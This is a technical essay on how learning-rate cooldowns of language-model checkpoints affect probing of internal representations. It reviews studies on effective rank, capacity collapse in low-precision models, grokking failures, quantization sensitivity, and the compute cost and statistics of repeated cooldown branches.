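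Rank can fall while decodability rises. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) trained probes at successive checkpoints to predict the correct answers to simple tasks. In its smallest networks, with 405,000 weights, the probes for addition, multiplication and sorting improved 3 to 11 times as much in deep layers as in shallow ones. RankMe, a measure of the activations' effective rank, also collapsed most in those deep layers.

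Kulkarni and colleagues also found that rank had little relationship with a model's own performance after they controlled for the training settings. Across their 108 models, the correlation between the rank of the last layer's activations and loss on familiar text was 0.77 before the controls, so models with a higher rank tended to do worse, and −0.12 after them.

### How a cooldown could help one probe and hurt another

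The following explanation is a hypothesis, and no experiment has tested it. Suppose a property has two equally common values and a probe reads it along one direction. The average activations for the two values lie a distance $\Delta$ apart, and examples of each value scatter around their average with standard deviation $s$. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, the best linear probe has accuracy

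$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below the given value. Here is an invented cooldown with two unrelated properties, each along its own direction:

| Property | $\Delta$ before → after | $s$ before → after | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present or past tense | 2.0 → 2.0 | 1.0 → 0.8 | 84% → 89% |
| Which of two synonyms the text used | 2.0 → 1.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 84% → 77% |

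Tense becomes easier to decode because the scatter shrinks. The scatter may shrink because part of it came from the noise that a high learning rate leaves in the weights.

The choice of synonym becomes harder to decode because the two averages move closer together. Training rewards a network for predicting the next token, and the exact word it has just read may matter less for that than the word's meaning. Weight decay could also shrink a feature that the gradients no longer support. A worse condition number might contribute, because the matrix then passes on some directions much more weakly than others. Decoding gets harder only if the gap between the averages shrinks relative to the scatter around them, for example because other parts of the network keep adding unrelated variation of the same size. If the gap and the scatter shrank together, a refitted probe would lose little.

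In this example, the effective rank of the two-dimensional activations starts at 2 and falls by less than 0.001. A researcher who tracked only the rank would miss that one probe gained five percentage points and the other lost seven.

### Which layers to probe

If the last layers change most during a cooldown, the measured effect of annealing depends on which layer the researcher probes. Suppose a probe scores 0.80 at layer 12 and 0.76 at layer 22 of a raw checkpoint, and 0.80 and 0.83 at the same layers of its cooled copy. The cooldown then adds nothing at layer 12 and 0.07 at layer 22. A researcher who reports only the best layer of each network would find a gain of 0.03, which is not the change at either layer.

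Taking the highest of 24 noisy layer scores for each network inflates the results, possibly more for some checkpoints than for others. It is safer to compare the same layer in both networks and publish the scores for all layers. If the study needs a single number, the researcher can use validation sentences to choose the layer before cooling the remaining checkpoints.

The position in the text at which to probe also needs to be chosen carefully. *Represented but misread* reports losses after post-training at the final position, in the upper third of the network. A probe at the words of the text being judged would have missed them. Post-training changes a model more than a cooldown does and uses different data, so any losses from a cooldown may differ in size.

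### Direct evidence for the method

No published study appears to have cooled several checkpoints from one training run and probed each cooled copy for a labelled property. The case for the method therefore rests on how the loss behaves, on benchmark scores and on the next-token probes from a single cooldown.

Recent probing studies still use raw checkpoints. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) covers 12 probing tasks at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, from step 1 to step 143,000. Its control tasks and three random seeds for every layer guard against memorization by the probe and against chance, but not against a changing learning rate. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) follows concepts through the checkpoints of seven models. It lists data, architecture and checkpoint schedule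 among the possible reasons for differences between model families, but not the learning rate.

Tian and colleagues cooled a series of checkpoints, starting a separate 100-billion-token decay run at each of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 trillion training tokens. They scored the results on benchmarks, as the LLM-jp-4 team did with its three branches. Models made by averaging four trunk checkpoints scored very close to the decayed ones. A benchmark tests the whole model, including its output layer, so we can't tell from these scores how much a newly fitted probe would gain.

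In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) come closest to studying labelled properties. Just before the network's output layer, they add a module that represents the text through human-readable concepts, with labels from a library of more than 33,000 concepts. They annealed the checkpoints from their scaling experiments and compared them with the unannealed ones on four measures of interpretability. One measure was a loss that should be low when the module keeps its labelled concepts separate from everything else, and it was three to ten times lower after annealing.

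That is a large effect, but the learning rate may not be its only cause, because the annealing phase also changed the concept module's training schedules. The module is also trained together with the network, whereas a probe is trained on a frozen one. The improvement could therefore come from the module, with the rest of the network's features changing little.

The published Gemstones checkpoints would allow a direct test, but the choice of score would matter, because the accuracy of simple probes often nears its maximum early in training. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), linear probes for 164 concepts had a median accuracy of 0.653 on an untrained network, 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint and 0.999 at the end of training. When accuracy is already this high, a cooldown could change the features considerably without visibly affecting the score.

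The margin, a continuous measure of how clearly the probe separates the two classes, did change in that study. Its median was 13.8 after 4 billion tokens, 16.5 after 84 billion and 14.8 at the end. A researcher would have to rescale the activations before comparing margins between raw and cooled networks.

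## When the cooldown itself destroys information

In the noise-floor model, extra time at a low learning rate never hurts, because the weights only settle further. *Linger and Lose* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports an exception in small language models with very coarse weights. Lowering the learning rate raised the measured store of facts almost immediately, but over the next few hundred passes through the data, many of these models lost the gain and much of their earlier capacity too.

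### Measuring facts per weight

The experiments use a test from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in which the researcher knows exactly how much information the training text contains. The text consists of short biographies of invented people. Each person has a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender, all drawn at random from lists of known length. Suppose a model's average loss is $p_1$ on a person's name and $p_2$ on the six attributes together. Its capacity, in bits per weight, is

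$$R = \frac{N}{P}\left[\max\left(0,\ \log_2 N_0 - \frac{p_1}{\ln 2}\right) + \max\left(0,\ \log_2 S_0 - \frac{p_2}{\ln 2}\right)\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of people, $P$ the number of weights, $N_0$ the number of possible names and $S_0$ the number of possible attribute combinations. Each term is the information in the facts minus the model's remaining uncertainty about them.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar trained models of 2.5 to 50 million weights at five precisions, from 16 bits down to ternary, where each weight in the main body of the network takes one of three values. Most of their experiments train a ternary model of about 25 million weights on facts about 1.12 million people, which is more than it can memorise. One exposure shows the model every person's facts once, and a full run lasts 1,000 exposures.

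When trained on a cosine schedule, this model finished with 9% of the capacity of a 16-bit model of the same size, although its perplexity was only 1.58 times as high. Measurements during training showed that it had learned far more and then lost most of it.

### Branches held at nine learning rates

The loss might have come from the falling learning rate or from the time spent at low rates. To separate the two, Paudel and Sheshappanavar took the final checkpoints of two runs trained at a constant rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, with capacities of 0.338 and 0.353. They branched each checkpoint nine times, kept the optimizer's state, and held each branch at a fixed rate. They counted a collapse when capacity had been above 0.25 and then fell below 0.2 at two evaluations in a row.

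| Fixed learning rate | Exposures | Branch from first run | Branch from second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 250 | No collapse | No collapse |
| 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 500 | No collapse | No collapse |
| 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 500 | No collapse | Collapse at 470 |
| 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 500 | Collapse at 220 | Collapse at 410 |
| 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 500 | Collapse at 260 | Collapse at 170 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 500 | Collapse at 270 | Collapse at 290 |
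| 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 500 | Collapse at 250 | Collapse at 270 |
| 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 500 | Collapse at about 420 | Collapse at 360 |
| 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 500 | Eroded to 0.215 | Collapse at 430 |

All eight branches with learning rates between 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁴ collapsed, although their rates never fell after the initial drop. Time at these rates was therefore enough to cause the collapse. Branches outside this range collapsed less often, but half of those held there for 500 exposures still did.

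In every branch whose learning rate dropped below 3 × 10⁻⁴, capacity rose from about 0.34 to between 0.40 and 0.49 within ten exposures, then eroded or collapsed over the following hundreds of exposures. We would expect the quick gain if the weights were settling, but the slow loss needs another explanation. Gradient noise is an unlikely cause, because halving the batch size makes the gradient noisier but didn't change the learning rate at which a cosine run collapsed. This evidence is weak because it comes from a single run.

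Raising the learning rate again did not repair the damage. After 250 exposures back at 5 × 10⁻⁴, three collapsed models averaged only 0.13 to 0.16, while a newly initialized model reached 0.27 in the same time. Resetting the optimizer made no clear difference.

### A 10% cooldown and a 33% cooldown

If time at low rates does the damage, a short cooldown should keep the early gain and avoid most of the later loss. Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared several schedules of 1,000 exposures each and counted how long each one stayed between 0.8 and 2 × 10⁻⁴:

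| Schedule | Exposures in that range | Average final capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 0 | About 0.34 |
| Cooldown over the last 10% | About 23 | 0.41 |
| Cooldown over the last 33% | About 75 | 0.26 |
| Cosine over the whole run | About 230 | 0.16 |

The 10% cooldown ended above the constant-rate runs, and the 33% cooldown ended below them. A researcher who tried only one length could conclude that annealing reveals stored facts or that it destroys them, depending on the length. One of the three runs with the longer cooldown collapsed, so its average is uncertain, and Paudel and Sheshappanavar claim only that the schedules rank in this order.

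They tested a 33% cooldown because Thomassen (2026) had found that this length gave the lowest loss in models with 6, 8 and 16 bits per weight. The loss is averaged over every token, including the easily predicted wording that all the biographies share, so a large change in a few facts barely changes it. When a model collapsed, its training loss rose by only 0.14 to 0.19. A longer cooldown can therefore lower the average loss while making the model worse on particular facts. This is a good reason to choose the cooldown length by measuring the property under study, as the pilot described earlier does.

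The advantage of the short cooldown shrinks quickly as precision rises. The short cooldown increased capacity over the cosine schedule by 166% in ternary models, 63% with 3-bit weights, 23% with 4-bit and 6% with 8-bit, but lowered it by 4% in 16-bit models. Most networks that researchers probe have weights of 16-bit precision or higher, so these results give little reason to expect a collapse in an ordinary cooldown. They don't rule one out, since one of three 16-bit models with 50 million weights also crashed, 70% of the way through its cosine schedule.

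### The unpredictable month

Paudel and Sheshappanavar traced the collapse to one part of the biographies, the month of birth. The ternary models never learned it and guessed at chance, which gives a loss of $\ln 12 \approx 2.48$. In one branch held at 1 × 10⁻⁴, the loss on the month rose from 2.58 to 7.21, while the losses on the day, the year and the birth city all fell slightly.

An increase of 4.63 nats equals 6.7 bits per person. With 1.12 million people and 27.3 million weights, that lowers the measured capacity by 0.27 bits per weight, enough to explain the branch's entire fall from 0.34 to 0.12. The model had come to assign very high probability to wrong months, and the formula subtracts the resulting penalty from the bits it counts for the other attributes.

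The fault lies in the output layer, which has one row of weights for every token. In one cosine run, the average length of the rows for the 12 months grew from 18.5 to 41.7, and the largest score for a month went from 431 to 11,879. Several changes to the text or the training tested this explanation:

| Change under the cosine schedule | Runs that met the collapse criterion |
|---|---|
| Remove the month | 0 of 2 |
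| Make the month depend on the person's first name | 0 of 2 |
| Replace the 12 months with 200 values | 0 of 2 |
| Move the birth date to the end of the biography | 2 of 2 |
| Remove the birth date and add an unrelated 12-value tag | 1 of 2 (both ended at the collapsed level) |
| Divide the output layer's learning rate by ten | 0 of 2 |

A probe replaces the output layer with a newly fitted classifier, so this failure might not affect it. The collapsed models still predicted birth cities and years as well as before, and they had never encoded the birth month. Paudel and Sheshappanavar also leave open how much knowledge was really lost, because a second estimate of capacity, based on how well the model compresses the biographies, showed no drop in the collapsed models with 25 million weights. They did not test natural text or models with more than 50 million weights.

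One of their checks does concern the features directly. After 250 exposures at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, a branch still had a capacity of 0.305. But joining its embeddings and output layer to its parent's internal layers reduced capacity to 0.02 or less, and the reverse combination did no better. At 4 × 10⁻⁴, the same exchange left capacity at nearly 0.3. A modest drop in the learning rate thus made parts of the raw and lower-rate networks incompatible, which is another reason to fit a new probe to the cooled copy.

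### Lower rates after grokking

A lower learning rate also failed to protect networks trained on modular addition. In *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026) trained small networks to compute $(a+b) \bmod 113$. Such networks often memorise their training examples first and learn to solve new ones much later, which is known as grokking. The networks in this study could then lose that ability.

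Janati and colleagues branched five networks after grokking, at step 6,000, and cut the hidden layers' learning rate from 0.03 to 0.003. These layers trained with Muon, an optimizer whose updates stay almost the same size even when the gradients become tiny. By step 100,000, all five networks had fallen below 90% accuracy on training and test examples at the same moment. This never happened in five matched branches that kept the original rate but used more accurate arithmetic in the loss. Rounding errors in the loss therefore mattered more than the size of the hidden layers' steps.

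These branches held a reduced learning rate in one part of the network and kept the original rates elsewhere, whereas a cooldown lowers every rate towards zero. They show that a tenfold cut doesn't reliably stabilise a network, but they don't show what a complete cooldown would do.

The failures in the original runs are more useful for a probing study. One network's test accuracy dropped to 0.93%, about chance level. Yet new linear decoders, fitted only on training examples, reached 98.2 to 100% accuracy using the activations of the five failed networks. The activations still contained the information, but a single update to the output layer had made the network decode it incorrectly.

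That did not hold for every architecture. In four networks with an added normalization step and accurate arithmetic, updates to the input embeddings caused the damage. New decoders then reached between 2.65% and 93.82% accuracy, compared with at least 98.15% just before the failure. A refitted probe can therefore work almost as well after a collapse or become nearly useless, and we can't tell which from the model's own accuracy.

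### Forgetting after a drop

Paudel and Sheshappanavar cite *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) for the finding that networks forget memorized examples fastest just after the learning rate drops. Jagielski and colleagues trained an image classifier for 90 epochs and divided its learning rate by ten at epoch 60. They added unusual examples at different times and then tested how long an attacker could tell that the network had trained on them.

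The network quickly forgot examples that it first saw after the drop in learning rate, but it forgot those from shortly before the drop much more slowly. Jagielski and colleagues attribute this to the size of the updates. The learning rate was ten times higher before the drop, so each later update could do less to erase an earlier example. This suggests that a sudden drop protects more of what the trunk has already learned than it destroys.

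A gradual cooldown may preserve less of the network's memory of earlier batches. *The AdEMAMix Optimizer* (2024) describes a run with 247,000 steps at a constant learning rate, followed by a linear cooldown of 50,000 steps. By the end of training, the network did not remember batches from before the cooldown. A linear cooldown starts at the trunk's full rate, so many large updates still follow those batches. This may explain why the result differs from the classifier's. Both studies measure memory of particular examples, whereas a property such as tense appears in almost every batch, so the network keeps relearning it.

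### Annealed networks are easier to damage

Annealing can also leave a network more sensitive to later changes in its weights. If a change $\Delta$ is small and the gradient is near zero, the loss rises by about

$$L(\theta+\Delta)-L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H\Delta,$$

where the matrix $H$ holds the curvatures of the loss. Curvature tends to rise during a cooldown, so the same change does more harm afterwards.

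Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, is one such change. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, measured the error it causes in SmolLM3, an open language model with 3 billion weights. The error stayed fairly constant through trillions of tokens at a steady learning rate and rose sharply once the rate fell. They also cooled copies of a 160-million-weight model at several points between 12 and 100 billion tokens. The quantization error was similar in all of them, which suggests that the cooldown mattered more than the amount of training.

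Fine-tuning gives similar results:

- Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, report that models with 1 and 8 billion weights did better after fine-tuning if their pretraining had no decay.
- In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) compared cooldown lengths in models with 60 million weights. A 20% cooldown gave the best pretraining loss, but 5%, the shortest they tried, gave the best balance between learning a new task and forgetting old abilities.
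- Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned checkpoints of SmolLM3. The features moved by a constant amount until the checkpoints came from the cooldown, and then by much more. The evidence is correlational, and Rofin and colleagues do not claim to have proved the cause.

Ordinary probing doesn't change the network's weights, so $\Delta$ is zero and the extra sensitivity doesn't affect the score. The sensitivity matters if the researcher fine-tunes each checkpoint before testing it, as Sobotka and colleagues did with their invented facts, or loads the network in 4-bit form to save memory. When Paudel and Sheshappanavar quantized a finished 16-bit model with a standard method, its capacity was 1.67 at 8 bits but only 0.14 at 4 bits. Raw and cooled networks should therefore run at the precision they were trained in.

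### Probing within the branch

A single probe at the end of a branch can't reveal whether decodability rose and then fell. The researcher should save several checkpoints during the cooldown and fit a new probe to each. Here is an invented example with the $1-\sqrt{x}$ shape:

| Share of cooldown completed | Learning rate as a share of the trunk's | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.80 |
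| 10% | 68% | 0.83 |
| 25% | 50% | 0.86 |
| 50% | 29% | 0.87 |
| 75% | 13% | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 |

The probe's score rose by 0.07 during the cooldown, then fell back to its starting value. The usual comparison of first and last scores would therefore show no effect of the cooldown.

Save points should include some early and some close to the end. In the fixed-rate branches of Paudel and Sheshappanavar, the whole early gain occurred within ten exposures, although a gradual cooldown would probably spread it out. In one of their runs with a 33% cooldown, capacity fell from 0.365 at exposure 975 to 0.263 at exposure 1,000, a drop that a researcher who stopped slightly earlier would have missed.

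A single low score does not establish a loss. Of the 13 fixed-rate branches whose capacity fell from above 0.25 to below 0.2, 12 rose back above 0.25 at least once, but none ended above it. One of the modular-addition networks recovered from 19% to 99.9% test accuracy within 300 steps. It is safer to require a fall at two neighbouring save points and to repeat the branch with the text in a different order.

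Comparing the highest score with the last one also exaggerates the fall. If five checkpoints have the same true score and independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest score will be about $1.2\sigma$ above the last on average. Choosing the two checkpoints in advance, such as the halfway and final ones, avoids this. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so with $\sigma = 0.01$ a fall of more than about 0.03 is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall of 0.07 in the example exceeds that.

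If the property appears in the model's output, the researcher can also record how well the model predicts it at each save point. If the model gets worse while the new probes stay accurate, the output layer has probably failed, as in the five modular-addition networks. If both get worse, the activations have probably changed in a way that makes the property harder to decode.

The researcher can probe the trunk at the same token counts to find out whether a later drop in the branch's score comes from the new text or the low learning rate. If the trunk's score falls too, the text is more likely the cause. If it doesn't, the researcher can run a second branch from the same checkpoint with a cooldown half as long to test whether less time at low rates avoids the drop.

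## How many branches to run and what they cost

Cooling ten checkpoints once each can add a fifth to the compute used for the trunk or more than double it, depending on how long the cooldowns are and where they start. Repeating each branch to measure chance variation multiplies that extra compute. Probing adds very little compute by comparison.

### Extra training steps

Suppose the trunk has $N$ steps and the researcher starts $B$ branches at steps $k_1,\dots,k_B$. If every cooldown lasts $K$ steps, the extra training as a share of the trunk is

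$$\frac{BK}{N}.$$

Ten branches of $0.02N$ steps therefore add 20%, wherever they start.

If each cooldown is instead a fixed fraction $c$ of its final network's training, the share becomes

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{\sum_i k_i}{N}.$$

With $c = 0.2$, a branch from step $k$ adds $0.25k$ steps, so late branches account for most of the added steps. Ten evenly spaced branches, at $0.1N, 0.2N, \dots, N$, add 137.5% of $N$. Ten branches at doubling intervals, from $N/512$ up to $N$, add only about 50%. Extending the doubling series to $N/1024$ and earlier would add almost no steps, because its starting steps always total less than $2N$.

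A branch that starts at the trunk's last step ends after the trunk does, so there is no trunk checkpoint at the same step to compare it with. The researcher can either extend the trunk or start the last branch early enough to finish at step $N$. With $c = 0.2$, the last branch would start at $0.8N$, and starting all the other branches proportionally earlier lowers the two totals to 110% and 40%. On a cosine trunk, each cooled branch also needs a constant-rate copy, which doubles the compute spent on branches.

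The amount of branch training relative to the trunk varies widely across published projects. The ten Gemstones branches took 55 billion tokens, or 16% of their 350-billion-token trunk. The four branches that Sartor and Mentasti ran on their gravitational-wave networks took 15 epochs, or 23% of the full 64. Tian and colleagues ran five cooldowns of 100 billion tokens each, a total of 5% of a 10-trillion-token trunk.

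The pilot that sets the cooldown length can take more training steps than the main study. In the invented pilot described earlier, cooling three checkpoints at five lengths takes 93,000 steps, while ten branches at the chosen length of 4,000 take 40,000. Stopping the pilot after the 8,000-step cooldowns, the shortest that can confirm the differences have settled, reduces its total to 45,000. The three pilot branches at the chosen length can also be reused in the final curve.

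### The bill for a model with 1 billion weights

Training a language model takes roughly $6PD$ arithmetic operations, where $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens. About a third of these operations run the text through the network, and the rest compute the gradients.

The Pythia models provide a realistic run length. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, give it as 143,000 steps with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 300 billion tokens in all. For a model with 1 billion weights, that comes to $1.8\times10^{21}$ operations. Ten branches would then add:

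| Plan | Extra tokens | Extra operations | Share of the trunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length, 2,860 steps each | 60 billion | $3.6\times10^{20}$ | 20% |
| Proportional length, doubling intervals | 150 billion | $9.0\times10^{20}$ | 50% |
| Proportional length, even spacing | 410 billion | $2.5\times10^{21}$ | 137.5% |

On a processor that sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second, the trunk takes 1,250 hours, the plan that needs the least compute takes 250, and the plan that needs the most takes about 1,700. Cooldowns can take a lot of compute even when they are a small share of a training run. The five cooldowns by Tian and colleagues, on a network with 1.4 billion active weights, used more than twice as many operations as this entire trunk.

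Probing needs only the model's forward pass, at about $2P$ operations per token, or $6\times10^{15}$ operations for 100,000 sentences of 30 tokens. Fitting a closed-form linear probe to 100,000 words with 2,048 activations each takes about $8\times10^{11}$ more. A thorough study might probe 16 layers for seven properties, with ten sets of training sentences and five penalties, which makes 5,600 fits. Together, these fits and the forward pass take about 0.03% of the compute for one 2,860-step branch, so there is little reason to limit the number of probes.

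Storage needs more planning. In 32-bit precision, the weights take 4 bytes each and AdamW's two running averages another 8, so a checkpoint that the researcher can branch from takes 12 GB. A copy used only for probing, with 16-bit weights, takes 2 GB. A Pythia run saves 154 checkpoints, which would take 1.8 TB in full or 0.3 TB as 16-bit weights alone. As a compromise, the researcher can save the complete state every 5,000 steps and only the weights at the other checkpoints, which takes about 0.6 TB. To branch at step 62,000, the researcher then loads the state from step 60,000 and repeats the trunk's next 2,000 steps. This should produce nearly the same network, although small numerical differences sometimes grow, as the experiments below show.

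### Where to place the branches

Raw checkpoints are cheap, so a run can save many of them. The Pythia runs save one at step 0, at every power of two up to 512, and then at every thousandth step. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, avoided the sudden change of interval by letting the gap grow steadily with the step $t$, as $g_0 + at$. The $n$th checkpoint then falls at about

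$$t_n = \frac{g_0}{a}\left(e^{an}-1\right).$$

The gaps between checkpoints grew from 100 steps at the start of a million-step run to 25,000 at the end, which gives $a \approx 0.025$ and 222 checkpoints.

Only a few checkpoints can have an annealed copy, and the best ones to choose depend on when the probed property changes during training. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven tasks, including parts of speech, named entities and sentiment. Scores began to improve around step 1,000 and rose rapidly until about step 10,000. After that, most stayed level, except in the smaller models.

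The first of ten evenly spaced branches would start at step 14,300, after that rise had ended. If the intervals doubled instead, four branches would start during the rise, but the last two would be 71,500 steps apart, too far to follow a slow late decline. The three earliest would also start during the warmup, which ended around step 2,000.

A mixed plan could start branches at steps 2,500, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000, and then every 20,000 steps up to 140,000. With 2,860-step cooldowns, these ten branches would use 20% of the trunk's training compute, and the last would end just before the trunk does. With the proportional rule, they would use 101%. A 2,860-step cooldown would more than double the training of the 2,500-step checkpoint, so that branch's score needs cautious interpretation. Starting branches less than one cooldown apart adds little detail, because each cooled score already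 reflects a full cooldown of further training.

Checkpoint spacing that works for a cosine run may be too wide for a trunk with a constant learning rate. van der Wal and colleagues measured the angle between probe directions at consecutive checkpoints. It peaked near the end of warmup and then fell to around 20 degrees, roughly following the learning rate. If the falling rate slowed the features down, they may keep moving faster in a constant-rate trunk, and the researcher would need closer checkpoints to follow them.

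### Small changes that grow

One branch per checkpoint gives one possible outcome of the cooldown. A different order of text, or even a rounding error, could have led to another. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, tested how much a small difference can matter. They trained a language model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps and copied it at ten checkpoints. In one copy they changed the weights $\theta$ in a random direction $r$,

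$$\theta' = \theta + \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta\rVert\,\frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert},$$

with $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, and then trained both copies on the same batches.

Two hundred steps after branching from the checkpoint at step 2,000, the copies disagreed about the most likely next token at 35.7% of positions and gave different answers to 16.2% of benchmark questions, though their losses remained nearly the same. On a sample of 200 questions about everyday physics, 28 answers changed while accuracy stayed at 56.0%.

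After 1,000 more steps of training, copies from step 4,000 disagreed about the next token at 1 to 1.5% of positions, compared with about 27% for copies from step 2,000. Changing AdamW's running averages instead of the weights had similar effects, so a branch that starts from rounded or rebuilt optimizer state may diverge from one that starts from the exact state.

The one-weight model of the noise floor does not predict this growth. In that model, two copies trained on the same batches have identical noise, so the distance between them shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta d$ at every step. A real network's curvature varies with its weights, so the same batch can push two copies in slightly different directions.

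Each pair of copies continued along the run's original warmup and cosine schedule, without a cooldown. The learning rate, calculated from the schedule's formula, was 87% of its peak at step 2,000 and 23% at step 4,000. Across the ten checkpoints, the learning rate correlated at 0.984 with the final separation between the copies' updates. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the sensitive and stable checkpoints also differ in training stage and optimizer state.

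A cooldown begins at the trunk's full learning rate, so two branches could separate early and then either settle in different places or drift back together as the rate falls. No experiment here shows which is more likely.

The effect was much weaker in a larger model. When Liu and colleagues continued training OLMo-2-1B at a far lower peak learning rate, copies with small changes disagreed at only about 2.3% of positions. In another version, they trained most of the weights with the Muon optimizer and gave some copies entirely different batches. After 200 steps on different text, these copies disagreed at 13.3% of positions when they started from step 250, 8.7% from step 1,000 and 3.0% from step 2,000. The learning rate fell over the same period, which gives some reason to hope that branches will agree better towards the end of a cooldown, though the later checkpoints had also trained for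 longer.

A network's top prediction can change without its probe score changing. If the network gives two tokens probabilities of 21% and 20%, a tiny shift can reverse their order, while the verb's tense may remain just as easy to decode. Liu and colleagues did not train classifiers to decode labelled properties, so their results can't show how much probe scores vary between annealed branches, though they are a reason to measure it.

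### Three kinds of repeat

A researcher can repeat the probe, the branch or the whole trunk. The resulting spreads answer different questions:

| Repeated part | What changes | Claim that the repeats can support |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The probe's starting weights or training sentences | A probe can decode the property from this particular network with about this accuracy |
| Branch | The order of the cooldown text | Two checkpoints of this trunk differ after cooling |
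| Trunk | The network's initial weights and the order of all its text | Networks trained in this way tend to develop like this |

A closed-form probe has no random starting weights, so repeating it requires a new sample of training sentences. For the branches, the researcher can shuffle the batches that the trunk used during the same stretch. Each branch will then have trained on the same text as the matching trunk checkpoint, but in a different order.

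Repeating the probe does not measure the other kinds of variation. Suppose a researcher cools two checkpoints once each and fits 20 probes to each cooled copy. The probe scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 points within each copy, and the two copies' averages differ by 1 point. Based on probe variation alone, the standard error of that difference is 0.09, so the evidence looks overwhelming. But if scores from separate branches of one checkpoint have a standard deviation of 1 point, the true standard error is 1.4, and the difference could easily be chance.

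The image-generator experiment by Hu and colleagues has the same limitation. They ran one cooldown from each of five points in a single trunk and evaluated each final network with three random seeds for generating images. Adding the cooldown to their usual weight averaging improved image quality at four starting points and slightly harmed it at one. They conclude that the benefit depends on when the decay begins, but with only one branch per starting point, the worse result could also come from the batches that branch used. The three seeds only measure variation in the images from a finished network.

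Repeating the trunk takes the most compute of any option, and the PolyPythias runs are the best public resource for it. They include ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. For each size, van der Wal and colleagues plotted the average and standard deviation of the probe scores across runs. The curves had largely the same shape in every run, which supports the idea that one trunk can reveal a general pattern.

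Two of the ten runs with 410 million weights were exceptions. Their training loss spiked, and their benchmark performance dropped suddenly. Someone who trained only one model of this size would have had a one-in-five chance of seeing such a drop, and might have reported it as a normal stage of learning.

Even ordinary runs disagreed on individual benchmark questions, although their average accuracy was consistent. For most of training, Cohen's kappa between runs was only about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than expected by chance. A probe's overall score may hide similar disagreement about particular words.

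All these probes used raw checkpoints from a cosine schedule, so the results don't show how much cooled scores vary between trunks. Each new seed changed both the initial weights and the batches, so their effects can't be separated. Each probe read a learned mixture of all layers, so a property could move between layers from one run to the next without changing the score much.

Chang and colleagues tracked the loss on a million individual tokens across five training runs of a model with 124 million weights. A token's learning curve in one run was typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than to 99.93% of other tokens' curves. The loss varied less for frequent tokens, both between neighbouring checkpoints and between runs. A probe for a property that depends on rare words may therefore need more repeats than one for tense.

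One of those five runs also had a small, temporary rise in loss around step 500,000. It was easy to recognise as an accident because the other four runs didn't have it. Comparing repeated branches from a single trunk could not have shown this, since they would all have inherited the trunk's history.

Training a second large trunk is often too expensive, so a researcher might use smaller models to test for variation between trunks. Van der Wal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between probe-score trajectories across model sizes. However, they computed it over all tasks and checkpoints together, so it mostly reflects the large early rise in scores and the differences between tasks. A late decline of one or two points that occurred only in the larger model would hardly lower the correlation.

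### How many branches per checkpoint

Let $\sigma_b$ be the standard deviation between branches from one checkpoint, and $\sigma_p$ the standard deviation between probes fitted to one network. With $n$ branches per checkpoint and $m$ probes per branch, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_p^2}{m}\right)}.$$

Extra probes shrink only the second term, and they are cheap enough to make it negligible. If the branches then differ by a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard errors are as follows. The last column gives the cost of cooling both checkpoints with branches of $0.02N$ steps:

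| Branches per checkpoint | Standard error of the difference | Share of the trunk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 4% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.7 | 16% |
| 8 | 0.5 | 32% |
| 16 | 0.35 | 64% |

With eight branches per checkpoint, a difference of more than about 1.1 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Halving the standard error again would require 32 branches per checkpoint, which would use more compute than the trunk. Researchers should therefore decide before a probing study how small a difference matters.

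A standard deviation estimated from few branches is uncertain. If three branches give an estimate of 1 point, the 95% range for the true value runs from about 0.5 to 6.3. With eight branches, it narrows to between 0.7 and 2.0. Combining the estimates from several checkpoints helps if they vary by similar amounts, but sensitivity differed greatly between the checkpoints that Liu and colleagues tested. Repeating branches from at least one early and one late checkpoint is worthwhile before assuming that a single value fits all.

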